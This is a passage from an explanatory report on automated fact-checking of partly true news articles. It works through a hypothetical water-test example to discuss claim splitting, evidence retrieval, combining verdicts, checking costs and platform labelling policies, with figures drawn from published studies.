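| Checker | Splitting method | Claims per answer | Recall | False alarm rate |
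|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | None | 1 | 26% | 16% |
| GPT-4o-mini | VeriScore | 23 | 57% | 49% |
| GPT-4o-mini | FActScore | 58 | 82% | 83% |
| MiniCheck | None | 1 | 81% | 77% |
| MiniCheck | VeriScore | 23 | 39% | 25% |
| MiniCheck | FActScore | 58 | 14% | 13% |

Splitting sharply raised recall for GPT-4o-mini and lowered it for MiniCheck, but each checker's false alarm rate moved in the same direction as its recall. Splitting therefore changed how readily each checker rejected an answer, but hardly improved its ability to tell faulty answers from sound ones. The best combination, MiniCheck with VeriScore, had a recall only 14 percentage points above its false alarm rate.

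The results probably move in opposite directions because of how the checkers score a text. MiniCheck seldom finds a long answer fully supported by a piece of evidence, but it can often find support for a single fact. GPT-4o-mini readily accepts a long answer, but splitting it into 58 claims gives the model many more chances to reject one. The result also depends on the rule for combining the verdicts.

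Some of the lost accuracy comes from bad splits and can be recovered by fixing them. When Hu and colleagues had a model check FActScore's splits for errors and revise them, GPT-4o-mini's balanced accuracy on the Bing Chat answers rose from about 50% to 57%. On a set of shorter ChatGPT answers, it rose from 58% to 67%, slightly above the 65% it reached without splitting.

Akhter and colleagues suspected that the evidence was the problem. They took 399 complicated claims from Twitter rumours about five news events and split them into 1,169 parts. Annotators labelled each part true, false or unverified, and marked the passages that justified the label. The language model Qwen3-14B then judged the original claims.

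The model's macro F1 was 0.564 when it received the whole claim and all the evidence. The score rose to 0.627 when the model received the claim split into parts, with the relevant passages and the annotators' correct label for each part, though it still often misjudged the whole claim. Without the labels, the score was 0.549, slightly lower than with no splitting. The improvement therefore depended on the annotators' labels, which a real system would not have.

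When the model had to rely on its own labels, F1 was 0.596 if it received matched passages for each part and 0.434 if it received all the evidence for every part. On another dataset, MMM-Fact, splitting without matched evidence or labels lowered F1 from 0.755 to 0.688.

Splitting can also distract a model. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that ClaimDecomp-style questions made the model less accurate at checking numerical claims, mainly because some questions led it away from the central fact. A question about the age of the pipes, for example, could lead a model away from the lead reading.

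The checkers in these experiments are small or old by the standards of late 2026. If strong checkers gain least from splitting, the newest models may gain little accuracy from it on short texts, though an article with 20 claims could be long enough to benefit. Splitting also lets a newspaper see which statement to correct, because each claim gets its own verdict, and a single accuracy figure doesn't capture this benefit. Akhter and colleagues leave open whether such verdicts would help journalists or just give them more to read.

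## Checking each claim against evidence

After splitting the water report, the software can look up the claim that the highest lead reading in Harnby's March 2026 water test was above the legal limit of 10 micrograms per litre. To show that the claim is false, it has to find the real reading, 4 micrograms, and recognise that this contradicts the claim. Either step can fail even if the other works.

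### From a query to a verdict

The software first turns the claim into a search query. A neutral question, such as "What was the highest lead reading in Harnby's March 2026 water test?", is less likely than the claim's own wording to favour pages that repeat the error.

A retrieval program then ranks passages by how well they match the query. Keyword methods score a passage by the query words it contains, giving more weight to rare words such as "Harnby". Embedding methods turn each text into a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists, so "lead reading" can match "Pb concentration". Many systems combine the two methods and use another model to re-rank the best results.

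Next, a language model reads the top few passages and decides how each one bears on the claim. Suppose the search for the Harnby reading returns these four:

| Passage | Relation to the claim |
|---|---|
| The council's March 2026 results, which give a maximum of 4 micrograms of lead per litre | refutes it, because 4 is below 10 |
| A council notice about replacing lead pipes in six streets | does not settle it |
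| A report of a reading of 12 micrograms in 2019 | does not settle it, because the year is wrong |
| A blog post that repeats the newspaper's story | supports it, but adds no independent evidence |

The right verdict is "refuted", with a link to the council's results so an editor can confirm it. A model could easily get this wrong if it overlooked the date of the 2019 report and counted the blog post as a separate source, because it would then have two passages for the claim and one against. If the search had found only the notice about the pipes, the right verdict would be "not enough evidence". Some systems also have a "conflicting evidence" label for credible sources that disagree.

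Other claims need several searches. To check whether the founder of a company was born in France, the software may have to find the founder's name, then the town of birth, then the country the town is in. Newer systems therefore let the model decide after each result whether to search again, open a page or stop. In *OpenFC*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to make these decisions with up to 30 searches and page visits per claim.

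### Why a search can miss one false detail

A search based on the whole water report could easily miss the false lead reading. Suppose the software retrieves eight passages, each equally likely to concern any of the 20 claims. The chance that none of them concerns the lead reading is (19/20)⁸, or about 66%, and in that case the model would receive only evidence that agrees with the article.

Searching for one claim at a time is better but still unreliable. AVeriTeC, a widely used collection of real claims from fact-checking organisations, pairs each claim with questions and answers that contain the evidence needed to settle it. *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) compares different searches on the same 20 claims. Searching for the claim alone found complete evidence for six, and searching with questions written by a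 model found it for nine. Questions from human annotators found it for 16, but the annotators could read the finished fact-check, which a system checking a new claim can't do. Combining many kinds of query, some of which drew on the annotators' questions and answers, raised the total to 19.

The slant of a query also affects which documents it retrieves. HerO, a fact-checking system that did well in the first AVeriTeC competition, has a language model write an imaginary fact-check and then searches for real documents that resemble it. Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, told the model to write one version that supported the claim and another that refuted it. Only 42% of all the documents retrieved were common to both versions. The final verdicts changed little, perhaps because the shared documents were the ones that mattered.

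Similarity measures are another problem because they give high scores to texts that share words and subjects, whether or not the texts agree. The simplest measure counts how often each word appears in each text and computes the cosine of the angle between the two lists of counts. A score of 1 means the texts use the same words in the same proportions, and 0 means they have no words in common. The table compares three passages with the sentence "The highest lead reading in Harnby was above the legal limit".

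| Passage | Similarity |
|---|---|
| The highest lead reading in Harnby was above the legal limit | 1.00 |
| The highest lead reading in Harnby was below the legal limit | 0.92 |
| Lead: maximum 4 µg/l | 0.14 |

A copy of the false sentence scores highest, its direct contradiction scores almost as high, and the laboratory record that settles the question scores lowest. The contradiction's high score is useful in a search because the checker needs to see that passage, but a high score doesn't mean that a passage supports the claim. Embeddings would probably score the laboratory record higher because they don't depend on exact words, but they also measure similarity rather than truth.

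In *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval*, Kargi, Uselis and Oh (2026) found a version of this problem in CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches a picture. They took a short correct description, such as "a dog", and added one plausible but false detail, such as "on a skateboard", which should lower the score. In 509 comparisons based on a standard set of captioned photographs, CLIP scored the correct description higher only 34.0% of the time, compared with 50% expected from random choice. When the false detail was a relation between two things, the figure was 27.8%.

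The researchers explain that CLIP learns to match pictures with whole captions, so nothing in its training forces it to check each part. A false detail can even raise the score if it fits the general scene. A caption with one false detail closely resembles an article with one false claim, but the experiment tested matching between text and images. It doesn't show that software for matching text to text gives higher scores to half-truths, and a language model that reads a passage and a claim together can use much more information than a similarity score provides.

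### Training on nearly identical passages

A checker can learn to detect small differences if the correct answers in its training examples depend on them. VitaminC, a dataset that Tal Schuster, Adam Fisch and Regina Barzilay published in 2021, pairs a claim with two nearly identical passages, only one of which supports the claim. Many of the passage pairs come from Wikipedia edits that changed a fact.

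For the Harnby claim, one passage might give the highest reading as 14 micrograms and the other as 4. A checker that relied on shared words would return the same verdict for both and get one wrong. A checker can get both right only by using the number. Training on such pairs improved accuracy by 10% on fact-checking tests designed to fool models.

Similar training also helped with images. Kargi and colleagues split each caption into objects and relations, and made a false version of each by changing as little as possible, such as "horse near barn" to "horse inside barn". They trained CLIP to score the true version higher. On the same photographs, the share of half-truths CLIP ranked correctly rose from 34.0% to 76.4% overall, and from 27.8% to 79.2% for relations.

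This training makes a checker more sensitive to the passage in front of it, but it doesn't help the software find the passage.

### Results with search and supplied evidence

DeVerna and colleagues compared models with and without evidence on more than 6,000 claims rated by PolitiFact. Some models could search the web. In another condition, the researchers supplied six summaries of PolitiFact articles, which a program had picked for their similarity to the claim. The table gives macro F1 on PolitiFact's six-level scale.

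| Model | No evidence | Web search | Summaries | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

Web search helped the GPT models a lot but made Gemini slightly worse. Without the summaries, Gemini gave a link in only 14 answers, so it may have barely used the search results.

The summaries helped all three models considerably, and DeVerna and colleagues conclude that the main limitation is access to the right information, not how models reason about it. But each summary ended with PolitiFact's own verdict, and the right summary was among the six for 98% of the claims, so a model could score well by finding the matching summary and copying its label. Web search allowed something similar, since 46% of GPT-4o's answers linked to the PolitiFact article that had rated the claim. The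 experiment shows that models can look up an existing fact-check, which is useful because people repeat false claims for years. It is much weaker evidence of whether they can assess a claim that nobody has checked, like the lead reading.

*Recon, Answer, Verify* shows how much such hints can matter. Shukla and colleagues took 2,982 PolitiFact claims, each with one of five labels, and had annotators delete every sentence of the evidence that gave away the verdict or contained the fact-checker's own analysis. This removed about 18% of the text. The macro F1 of Gemma 2 9B, a small model that answered directly from the evidence, fell from 0.59 to 0.20, about the same as random guessing.

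The question-and-answer system in the same paper did better. Its best version scored 0.38 with the cleaned evidence and 0.45 with the original, compared with 0.26 when it answered the questions from memory. Evidence helped even without the hints, but much less than one would expect from the PolitiFact summaries. The cleaned evidence seems good enough for people, because three annotators and PolitiFact agreed fairly well on a sample of 200 claims (a kappa of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

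AVeriTeC tests the whole procedure, including the search for evidence. *ClaimCheck* (2025) reports accuracy on AVeriTeC's 500 development claims as 53.2% for GPT-4o on its own, 72.4% for a fact-checking system built on GPT-4o, and 75.2% for HerO. Because 61% of the claims are false, a program that always answered "refuted" would be right more often than GPT-4o on its own.

The 2025 AVeriTeC competition used a stricter measure, which counted a correct verdict only if the system had also found more than half of the facts in the reference evidence. The winner scored 33.2% on 1,000 new claims. The competition also required models that could run on a single modest graphics card in about a minute per claim, so the score doesn't show that systems got worse. The measure can be too harsh on a system that finds different but equally good evidence. Human reviewers rated almost 80% of the evidence samples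 they checked mostly or very relevant, yet 41% of the samples covered little or none of the reference evidence.

All the systems did badly on claims about numbers, which is bad news for the water report. The winner scored 17% on numerical claims, compared with 40% on claims about events and properties and 49% on quotations. (A 2026 follow-up, *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (2026), deals with claims that combine images and text.)

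OpenFC is a fairer test of checking new claims because it blocks fact-checking sites and any page published after the claim. It averaged 70.4% accuracy across six collections of claims, with a macro F1 of 63.3%. The date rule would exclude a blog post that copied the Harnby story, but it would also exclude a correction from the council.

### Wrong verdicts despite complete evidence

Finding the evidence doesn't guarantee a correct verdict. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, on 293 claims from AVeriTeC and two collections based on Wikipedia. In one condition, it could search only small stores of relevant evidence. The model received all the necessary evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any, but the system still returned the wrong verdict on 56 of them, about a quarter.

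Some of these mistakes had little to do with understanding the evidence. For the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions, the model found a sentence that contradicted it and correctly reasoned that the claim was false, but then wrote "supported" as its verdict. A safety rule detected the mismatch and changed the verdict to "not enough information", which was also wrong. Another rule, which required an extra check on claims about what somebody said, held back a correct verdict on the claim that "35% of revenue goes to states" because it treated "states" as a verb.

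In other cases, the model didn't take a simple step beyond the text, such as dividing two numbers to check a percentage. The Harnby claim needs a similar but easier step if the council's page gives the reading and the legal limit is published elsewhere.

Larger models don't always check claims more accurately. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues gave models 300 AVeriTeC claims with the necessary evidence, mixed with passages about other claims. A model with 9 billion parameters judged 186 claims correctly, while one with 27 billion from the same family judged only 156 correctly because it declined to decide far more often. Asking the smaller model five times and taking the majority verdict raised its total to 196. All these models are much smaller than the leading models of late 2026, which may have different error rates.

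### Half-truths and mixed evidence

Overall scores can hide very poor results on the middle labels. For each correct label, the next table shows the share of AVeriTeC claims for which systems in the 2025 competition found adequate evidence and gave the right verdict.

| Correct label | Winner | Average of seven systems |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted | 40% | 28% |
| Supported | 18% | 22% |
| Not enough evidence | 10% | 3% |
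| Conflicting evidence or cherry-picking | 6% | 2% |

Only 17 of the 1,000 claims (1.7%) had the "conflicting" label, so the winner's 6% probably means one of those 17. With so few, never using the label barely lowers a system's score, and Akhtar and colleagues report that some teams left out the rare labels altogether.

Performance on claims that PolitiFact rated Half True depended heavily on the evidence provided. In DeVerna and colleagues' study, GPT-4o with web search and the summaries had an F1 of 0.97 on these claims, slightly better than its 0.95 on True ones. Llama 3.2 3B, the weakest model, had an F1 of zero on Half True claims when it had no evidence. But the summaries stated the rating, so GPT-4o's score doesn't show that it could recognise a half-truth for itself.

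*Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) tested this ability more directly. Models received the evidence for 150 AVeriTeC claims labelled "conflicting", plus a detailed definition of the label, three examples and an instruction not to pick a side. Four recent models still answered "supported" or "refuted" for between 21% and 48% of the claims, and a three-model voting panel did so for 19%. For example, the panel answered "refuted", with an average confidence of 0.96, for the claim that face masks cause a lack of oxygen. The evidence refuted this claim for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear certain masks for a long time.

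The models often seemed able to detect the conflict. When Xu asked separately whether the evidence both supported and contradicted a claim, two of the models answered yes for about two thirds of the claims on which they had given a one-sided verdict. The results on VitaminC-Mixed, a test with constructed examples, were similar, at 24% to 38%. But nobody has independently confirmed the AVeriTeC labels, and reasonable people might call some of these claims false.

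This is another reason to check small claims in partly true misinformation. The evidence on the lead reading alone all points the same way, so a model doesn't have to reconcile conflicting evidence.

### Claims with no published evidence

Software can only find published evidence. If the council never put the March results online, the right verdict on the lead reading would be "not enough evidence". Models are bad at reaching this verdict when they have plenty of material on the same subject.

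*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* includes 65 claims that Wikipedia could not settle, according to the people who labelled them. For 39 of these, the small stores contained nothing on the subject, and the system made only one mistake. For the other 26, the stores contained sentences about a related claim, and the system made 15 mistakes.

Pavlíček and colleagues then let the system search all of Wikipedia, where almost every subject has a page. It was right about only 14 of the 65 claims, down from 49, and nearly all its mistakes were firm verdicts of "supported" or "refuted". It was right about 101 of the 128 Wikipedia claims that did have evidence, both before and after the change, so the whole loss came from the claims without evidence. The annotators may have missed some evidence, so a few of the firm verdicts could be right, but probably not enough to explain the drop.

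Completely irrelevant passages are less of a problem. When Pavlíček and colleagues removed the real evidence for their 300 claims and left only passages about other claims, the models reached a firm verdict on only 7% to 14% of the claims. The water report is closer to the harder case, because a model could easily mistake true pages about Harnby's lead pipes for evidence of a high reading.

A human fact-checker could phone the council or the laboratory. Fact-checkers consulted experts on 30% of the claims in the 2025 AVeriTeC test set, which suggests that published text may often not be enough. New claims pose the same difficulty until the evidence is published. DeVerna and colleagues did not test breaking news, and most of the claims in their study were old enough for fact-checks to be available online.

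### Planted evidence

The procedure also assumes that the evidence is genuine. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026), the main fact-checking datasets all provide clean and complete evidence, so good results on them don't show how a model would handle a forged laboratory report.

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Facade of Truth*, tested models with fabricated evidence. They started from real news articles and made 4,800 false or misleading claims of three kinds, one of which combined accurate context with invented details, as partly true misinformation does. Language models then wrote supporting evidence and revised it to make it harder to disprove. Other models rated how credible each claim was, from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe). These are the average ratings from GPT-5:

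| Kind of claim | Without evidence | With fabricated evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious falsehood | 1.19 | 2.86 |
| Accurate context with invented details | 1.70 | 3.65 |
| Subtle distortion or omission | 1.94 | 3.91 |

With the fabricated evidence, GPT-5's average credibility rating for the partly true claims was above the midpoint of 3. Obvious falsehoods also gained credibility, but their average stayed below the midpoint. Across all the models, fabricated evidence raised the ratings by an average of 93%. It also led them to replace a cautious recommendation, such as waiting for confirmation, with a riskier one in 29% of cases.

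These results don't necessarily mean the models reasoned badly. It is reasonable to find a claim more credible after reading good evidence for it, and the test asked the models to rate each claim with the evidence provided, not to investigate its source. Human experts also found the fabricated evidence fairly convincing, with an average credibility rating of 3.79 out of 5. But it is dangerous to treat whatever a search returns as true. As a defence, Wan and colleagues had another model look for signs of deceptive intent and issue a warning, which consistently reduced the effect of the fabricated evidence. Such a warning is useful only if it doesn't also make models distrust genuine evidence.

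In Harnby, someone could post a forged certificate showing 14 micrograms, and several websites could report it. A checker that counted websites would find strong support for the false claim. To reach the right verdict, it would have to trace the reports back to the certificate and compare the certificate with the laboratory's own record, if that record is public.

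## Turning many claim verdicts into one decision about the article

After every claim in the water report has a verdict, an editor or a platform still has to decide whether to publish the article, hold it for review or attach a warning. Software that makes or helps make this decision needs a rule for combining the 20 verdicts into one, and a bad rule can lead to the wrong decision even when every verdict is correct.

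### Two simple rules

The simplest rule, which FActScore uses, is to report the share of claims that the evidence supports. Even if every claim is checked correctly, the water report scores 95%, because of the same dilution that weakens style-based detectors.

The checker's mistakes make the score even less useful. Suppose it rejects 80% of false claims but also 5% of true ones. An accurate article with 20 claims would then score 95% on average, and the water report would score about 91%. An accurate article's score would vary by about five percentage points by chance, so no cutoff could reliably separate the two.

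The opposite rule is to flag an article if any of its claims fails. Let s be the checker's recall on single claims and f its false alarm rate on single claims, and take an article with n claims, one of them false. The article escapes only if the checker accepts the false claim, which has probability 1 − s, and also accepts all the true ones, which has probability (1 − f)^(n−1) if its mistakes are independent. This gives:

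article recall = 1 − (1 − s)(1 − f)^(n−1)

An accurate article escapes only if the checker accepts all n claims:

article false alarm rate = 1 − (1 − f)^n

The table shows the results for 20 claims and s = 80%. The precision column assumes that one article in ten contains a false claim.

| False alarm rate per claim | Article recall | Article false alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92% | 64% | 14% |
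| 0.5% | 82% | 9.5% | 49% |

Out of 1,000 articles, the checker with the 5% rate would flag 92 of the 100 false ones and 577 of the 900 accurate ones. Cutting the rate to 0.5% would remove 491 of the wrong flags and ten of the correct ones, but about half of the remaining flags would still be wrong. Even at the lower rate, the share of accurate articles flagged would rise with the number of claims, reaching 33% at 80 claims.

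The 92% recall on articles is also higher than the checker's recall on single claims, so it overstates how often the checker finds the false claim. In about 12 of the 92 false articles it flags, the checker has accepted the false claim and rejected a true one. An editor who trusted those verdicts would change an accurate sentence and leave the error in place.

### What independence assumes

Independence means that a mistake on one claim doesn't change the chance of a mistake on the next. The formulas also use the same f for every true claim. Real mistakes probably cluster. A checker that finds little information about a small town will struggle with most of an article about it, and one that confuses two water tests may get several claims wrong.

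Clustering lowers the article false alarm rate. If f were 1% in half of the articles and 9% in the other half, the average would still be 5%, but the checker would flag 52% of accurate articles instead of 64%. In the most extreme case, the checker would reject every claim in one of every 20 accurate articles and none in the rest, so it would flag only 5%. The 64% figure is therefore probably an overestimate for a checker with that average, but the rule would be usable only if the clustering were very strong.

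On the other hand, a 5% false alarm rate is optimistic for disputed claims. Grok 4.3 with web search was the best system that Singh and colleagues tested on their claims from X, with a macro F1 of 83.8%. If it made mistakes equally often on true and false claims, it would be wrong about roughly 15% of each, and would flag 96% of accurate articles with 20 such claims. Most claims in a news report are easier to check because nobody disputes them, such as the claim that the inspectors sampled 40 taps.

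### Reducing the false alarms

The next table compares several ways to make the rule less quick to flag an article. All start from a checker with s = 80% and f = 5%, and the precision column again assumes that one article in ten is false.

| Rule | Article recall | Article false alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag if any of the 20 claims fails | 92% | 64% | 14% |
| Flag if at least two claims fail | 55% | 26% | 19% |
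| Flag if any claim fails at a stricter threshold (s = 60%, f = 0.5%) | 64% | 9.5% | 43% |
| Flag if two independent checkers reject the same claim | 66% | 5% | 60% |
| Flag if any of three central claims fails | 82% | 14% | 39% |

Requiring two failed claims before flagging an article doesn't suit partly true misinformation. The water report has only one false claim, so the software could flag it only if it also wrongly failed a true one. A checker that made fewer of these mistakes would therefore miss more such articles. With f at 0.5%, article recall would drop to 7%.

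It is better to demand stronger evidence for each rejection. The system that Pavlíček and colleagues tested accepts "supported" or "refuted" only if the model has found a passage that backs that verdict with a confidence of at least 0.6. Otherwise the verdict becomes "not enough information". The trade can be worthwhile. In the table's invented figures for the stricter threshold, recall on single claims falls by a quarter, but precision for articles triples.

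A threshold like this also requires deciding how to count unresolved claims. Counting them as failures will flag a lot of honest local reporting, because councils don't publish everything, while counting them as passes will let the water report through whenever the test results aren't online. The best option is probably to show them to an editor in a separate list.

*GauntletScore* (2026) describes a checker that counts a contradiction only if two of its readers agree on it. This rule has the highest precision in the table, but only because the two readers' mistakes there are independent. Two language models trained on similar text and reading the same misleading passage may well make the same mistake. If both wrongly rejected the same 3% of true claims, the article false alarm rate would be 46%.

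Agreement can also save work. In *GauntletScore*, two readers agreed with high confidence that 5,911 of 29,320 test claims were supported, and they were right on 98.7% of these. The system consults a slower, more expensive third reader only on the rest. The test supplied the evidence for each claim, so these figures don't count mistakes in searching for it.

#### Weighting by importance

Another remedy is to give more weight to the claims that the article's conclusion depends on. If the lead reading counted ten times as much as any other claim, the water report's average would fall from 95% to 66%. The software could instead apply the "any failure" rule only to the central claims, as in the last row of the table. In the water report, the central claims might be that the test took place, that the limit is 10 micrograms and that the highest reading was above it.

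The difficulty is deciding which claims are central. *DeepFact* (2026), which deals with long research reports written by AI, uses a five-level scale. The top level is for "backbone" claims, which are essential to the report's thesis, and the next is for key evidence that directly supports them. *MAD-Fact* (2025) instead collects several reference answers to the same question and gives more weight to facts that appear in more of them. That could work for a widely covered national story, but the Harnby newspaper may be the only one that reported the test.

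If the false claim were not among the three that the software checks, article recall would be 14%, the same as the false alarm rate and therefore no better than chance.

#### Graded verdicts

A checker can also return a probability for each claim instead of a yes or no. Suppose it gives each of the 19 true claims in the water report a 98% chance of being true and the lead reading a 10% chance. The average is 94%, compared with 98% for an accurate article of the same length. Multiplying the probabilities, again assuming independence, gives the chance that every claim is true, which is 7% for the water report and 67% for the accurate article. Multiplication separates the two articles far better, but it gives longer articles lower scores, so an accurate article with 80 claims would score only 20%. Using the lowest single probability avoids this problem, but one badly misjudged claim is enough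 to make an accurate article look false.

Grades still need a rule for combining them. *VeriTaS* (2026), a collection of fact-checked claims that often include images or video, rates several properties of each claim from −1 to +1, including its truth and whether missing context creates a false impression. It counts the claim as "compromised" if any one property fails.

Combining verdicts on very small pieces also risks missing a false link between two true pieces, because the split may have removed it. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) presents a system that splits a claim into who, what, when, where, why and how, combines the results into a verdict, and then checks that verdict against the full claim. If a passage of evidence directly supports or contradicts the whole claim, the system changes the verdict to match. This would be hard to extend to a whole article, since hardly any passage will bear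 on all 20 claims.

#### Human review

False alarms do less damage if a person reviews each rejected claim before anything happens to the article. The 1,000 articles in the example contain 20,000 claims. The checker with a 5% false alarm rate would reject 1,075 of them, including 80 of the 100 false ones. At ten minutes per claim, reviewing the rejected claims would take about 180 hours, compared with more than 3,300 hours to check every claim by hand. With a 0.5% false alarm rate, the review would take about 30 hours.

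So a checker that is far too unreliable to label articles automatically can still be useful for choosing which claims people should review. *DeepFact* selects claims for human annotators based on how central they are and how likely they are to be wrong according to an automatic checker. But reviewers cannot catch the 20 false claims that the software accepted, because they never see them. They may also become careless if 13 out of every 14 claims they review turn out to be true.

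### What checking costs

*VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the cost of writing misinformation with the cost of checking it. The test covers 5,880 combinations of seven language models, seven ways of getting a model to write misinformation, 60 news topics and two tasks. The tasks were to invent a misleading article about a topic and to rewrite a factual article to make it misleading. The results below exclude the requests that models refused.

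An AI agent with web search, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, then checked the articles. Generating an article cost 1.45 US cents on average and checking it cost 17.9 cents, about 12 times as much. The ratio ranged from 3.6 for the most expensive writing model to 169 for the cheapest. It varied mostly because the cost of writing ranged from 0.13 to 4.34 cents, while checking always cost between 15 and 22 cents.

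Web searches made up about two thirds of the checking cost. The researchers assumed a price of 2.5 cents per search, which implies that the average article received fewer than five searches. A separate search for each claim in the water report would cost 50 cents, not counting the cost of running a model on the results.

Whether this is expensive depends on how many articles are checked. A newspaper could check 100 of its own articles a day for about $18, but a platform checking a million posts a day at the same rate would spend about $179,000 a day. Human review of false alarms could easily cost more than the software. If a reviewer earns $30 an hour and spends ten minutes on each rejected claim, reviewing the false alarms from the checker with a 5% false alarm rate would cost more than $5 per article, about 30 times as much as the agent. Lowering the false alarm rate would then save far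 more money than making searches cheaper.

The rewrites are the closest thing in *VEX-Bench* to partly true misinformation. The table gives unweighted averages over the seven methods, calculated from the published results. The last three rows are scores out of 100 from a language model that read each article without checking facts.

| Measure | Fabrications | Rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that the agent found supported | 26% | 63% |
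| Names and attributions that matched real ones | 33% | 46% |
| Apparent credibility of sources | 68 | 74 |
| Resemblance to real journalism | 65 | 66 |
| Apparent effort needed to check | 58 | 51 |

Rewrites had more supported claims than fabrications did with all seven methods, and their sources looked more credible with six. Huang and colleagues explain that a rewrite inherits real institutions and attributions from the original article. They also say that rewrites look more like real journalism, but the average difference is tiny, and with three of the methods the fabrications looked more like it.

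Rewrites seemed easier to check. This makes sense because readers can trace many of the facts in a rewrite to public sources, whereas an invented study or expert may leave nothing to find. But the score measures how difficult an article looks, and the published costs aren't separated by task, so it is unclear whether rewrites cost less to check. If fact-checkers choose articles by appearance, a credible article full of traceable facts might also seem less urgent than it is.

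Most of these rewrites were much less accurate than the water report. Even with the method that kept the most facts intact, the agent found only 83% of claims supported, which would mean three or four unsupported claims out of 20. The original factual articles scored about 96%. A cutoff of 90% would separate those two averages, but the water report, with 95% of its claims supported, would still pass.

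The 96% figure means that the agent failed to support about 4% of the claims in ordinary factual articles. Some of these may be journalists' mistakes, and others may be true claims without public evidence. If such claims were spread independently over articles with 20 claims each, 56% of the articles would contain at least one. A rule that flags every article with an unsupported claim would then flag most ordinary news.

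### How platforms treat partly false posts

Meta has its own rule for how the professional fact-checkers it works with should combine verdicts. Its *Content ratings fact-checkers use* defines partly false content as content with some factual inaccuracies. This includes posts in which some key claims are true and others false, as long as the false ones don't outweigh the rest. The rating therefore depends on how important the claims are, and one false key claim can be enough, as in the example of a policy argument that rests on several key claims, one of them provably false. Wrong numbers can also make content partly false if they could be an interpretation of something that really happened, so the water report would probably be "partly false" rather than "false". "Missing context" is a separate rating for content that implies a false claim without stating it.

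The rating determines what Meta does with a post. According to Meta's *How fact-checking works*, the company dramatically reduces the distribution of false and altered posts, and reduces that of partly false posts less. Meta's *Fact-Checked Misinformation* says the company generally labels posts with missing context but does not limit their distribution. Meta rejects advertisements with any of these ratings. Pages that repeatedly share false or altered content face penalties, such as losing the ability to earn money from posts, but a page that specialised in partly false articles would apparently avoid them.

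Software has a limited role in this system. It flags posts that are likely to be misinformation, partly based on how people respond to them, and Meta may show these lower in the feed until a fact-checker has reviewed them. It also finds near-identical copies of posts that fact-checkers have already rated. Meta generally doesn't extend a label to posts that make a similar claim in different words, because a small change in wording can make a false claim true. This precaution is sensible, since an article's only error may be a single word, such as "above".

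These ratings no longer apply in the United States, where Meta ended the programme in 2025 and replaced it with notes written by users. Meta's *Community Notes*, updated in September 2026, lists 16 Latin American countries where the company is testing the same change, and reports no changes elsewhere. Meta gave no timeline for ending fact-checking in those 16 countries, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). The Oversight Board is a quasi-independent body that Meta funds to review its moderation decisions. Its *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* cites media reports that Meta renewed its contracts with fact-checkers outside the United States for 2026, but for less money.

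Community Notes, which Meta and X both use, don't require combining verdicts on separate claims because they give the post no overall rating. On Meta's platforms, a contributor writes up to 500 characters and links to a source, and Meta publishes the note if enough people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. The note does not affect how widely the post spreads. For the water report, a contributor could tell readers much more than the label "partly false" does by writing that the highest reading was 4 micrograms, below the limit of 10, and linking to the council's results.

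The form for writing notes on X, which *Request a Note* (2025) reproduces, also has separate options for a factual error, missing context and an unverified claim presented as fact.

The main weakness of notes is that most misleading posts never get one. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) reports that X shows only 11% of the notes contributors submit. Wack and Warren found a displayed note on 3.3% of 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok to verify. Many of those posts were accurate, so they needed no note, but of the posts Grok answered about, it rated 20% mixed and another 38% false.

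Notes can also arrive late. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) covers about 30,000 health-related notes on X. The median time from a misleading post to its first note was 10.4 hours. Raters never reached a verdict on 87.9% of the notes, and for the rest they typically took another 7.2 hours.

Meta's programme is newer, and the company has published little data about it. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, reports that its 1.4 million contributors had produced just over 50,000 published notes in a year and a half, or about one for every 28 contributors. Meta says that it now labels twice as many posts a day in the United States as it did under the fact-checking programme, but these seem to be largely different posts. Indicator's *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact checking* found notes on only 3.0% of the Instagram posts that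 the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025, compared with 20.5% on X.

Notes also don't always correct errors. For *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians*, Mantzarlis (2026) collected 6,519 notes that Meta published in the month before the US midterm elections. Some refuted claims by politicians, but many gave opinions or unnecessary context instead of checking a fact.

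## Marking the exact words or facts that are false

Some software tries to mark the false sentence, fact or word instead of labelling a whole article "partly false". An editor could then correct the water report without withdrawing it, and residents could still rely on the other 19 claims.

Locating a falsehood is a separate task from giving a verdict, because a detector can give the right verdict on the water report but flag the wrong sentence. Splitting the text into claims and checking each one narrows the search, but it changes the wording. One such claim is that the highest lead reading in Harnby's March 2026 water test was above the legal limit, but those exact words don't appear in the article. The software still has to match the claim to a sentence and decide whether to mark "highest", "lead" or "above".

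Most datasets, including MANYFAKE, label only whole articles, so researchers can't use them to test this.

### Whether marks help people

The best evidence that pointing to exact words helps comes from people checking AI-written text against its source. *Traceable Text* (2024) describes a tool that links phrases in a summary to the matching passages in the original. When a summary contained an invented detail, participants answered 70% of questions correctly with the links and 12.5% without them. They also took less time with the links, averaging 1.8 minutes compared with 2.9 without them.

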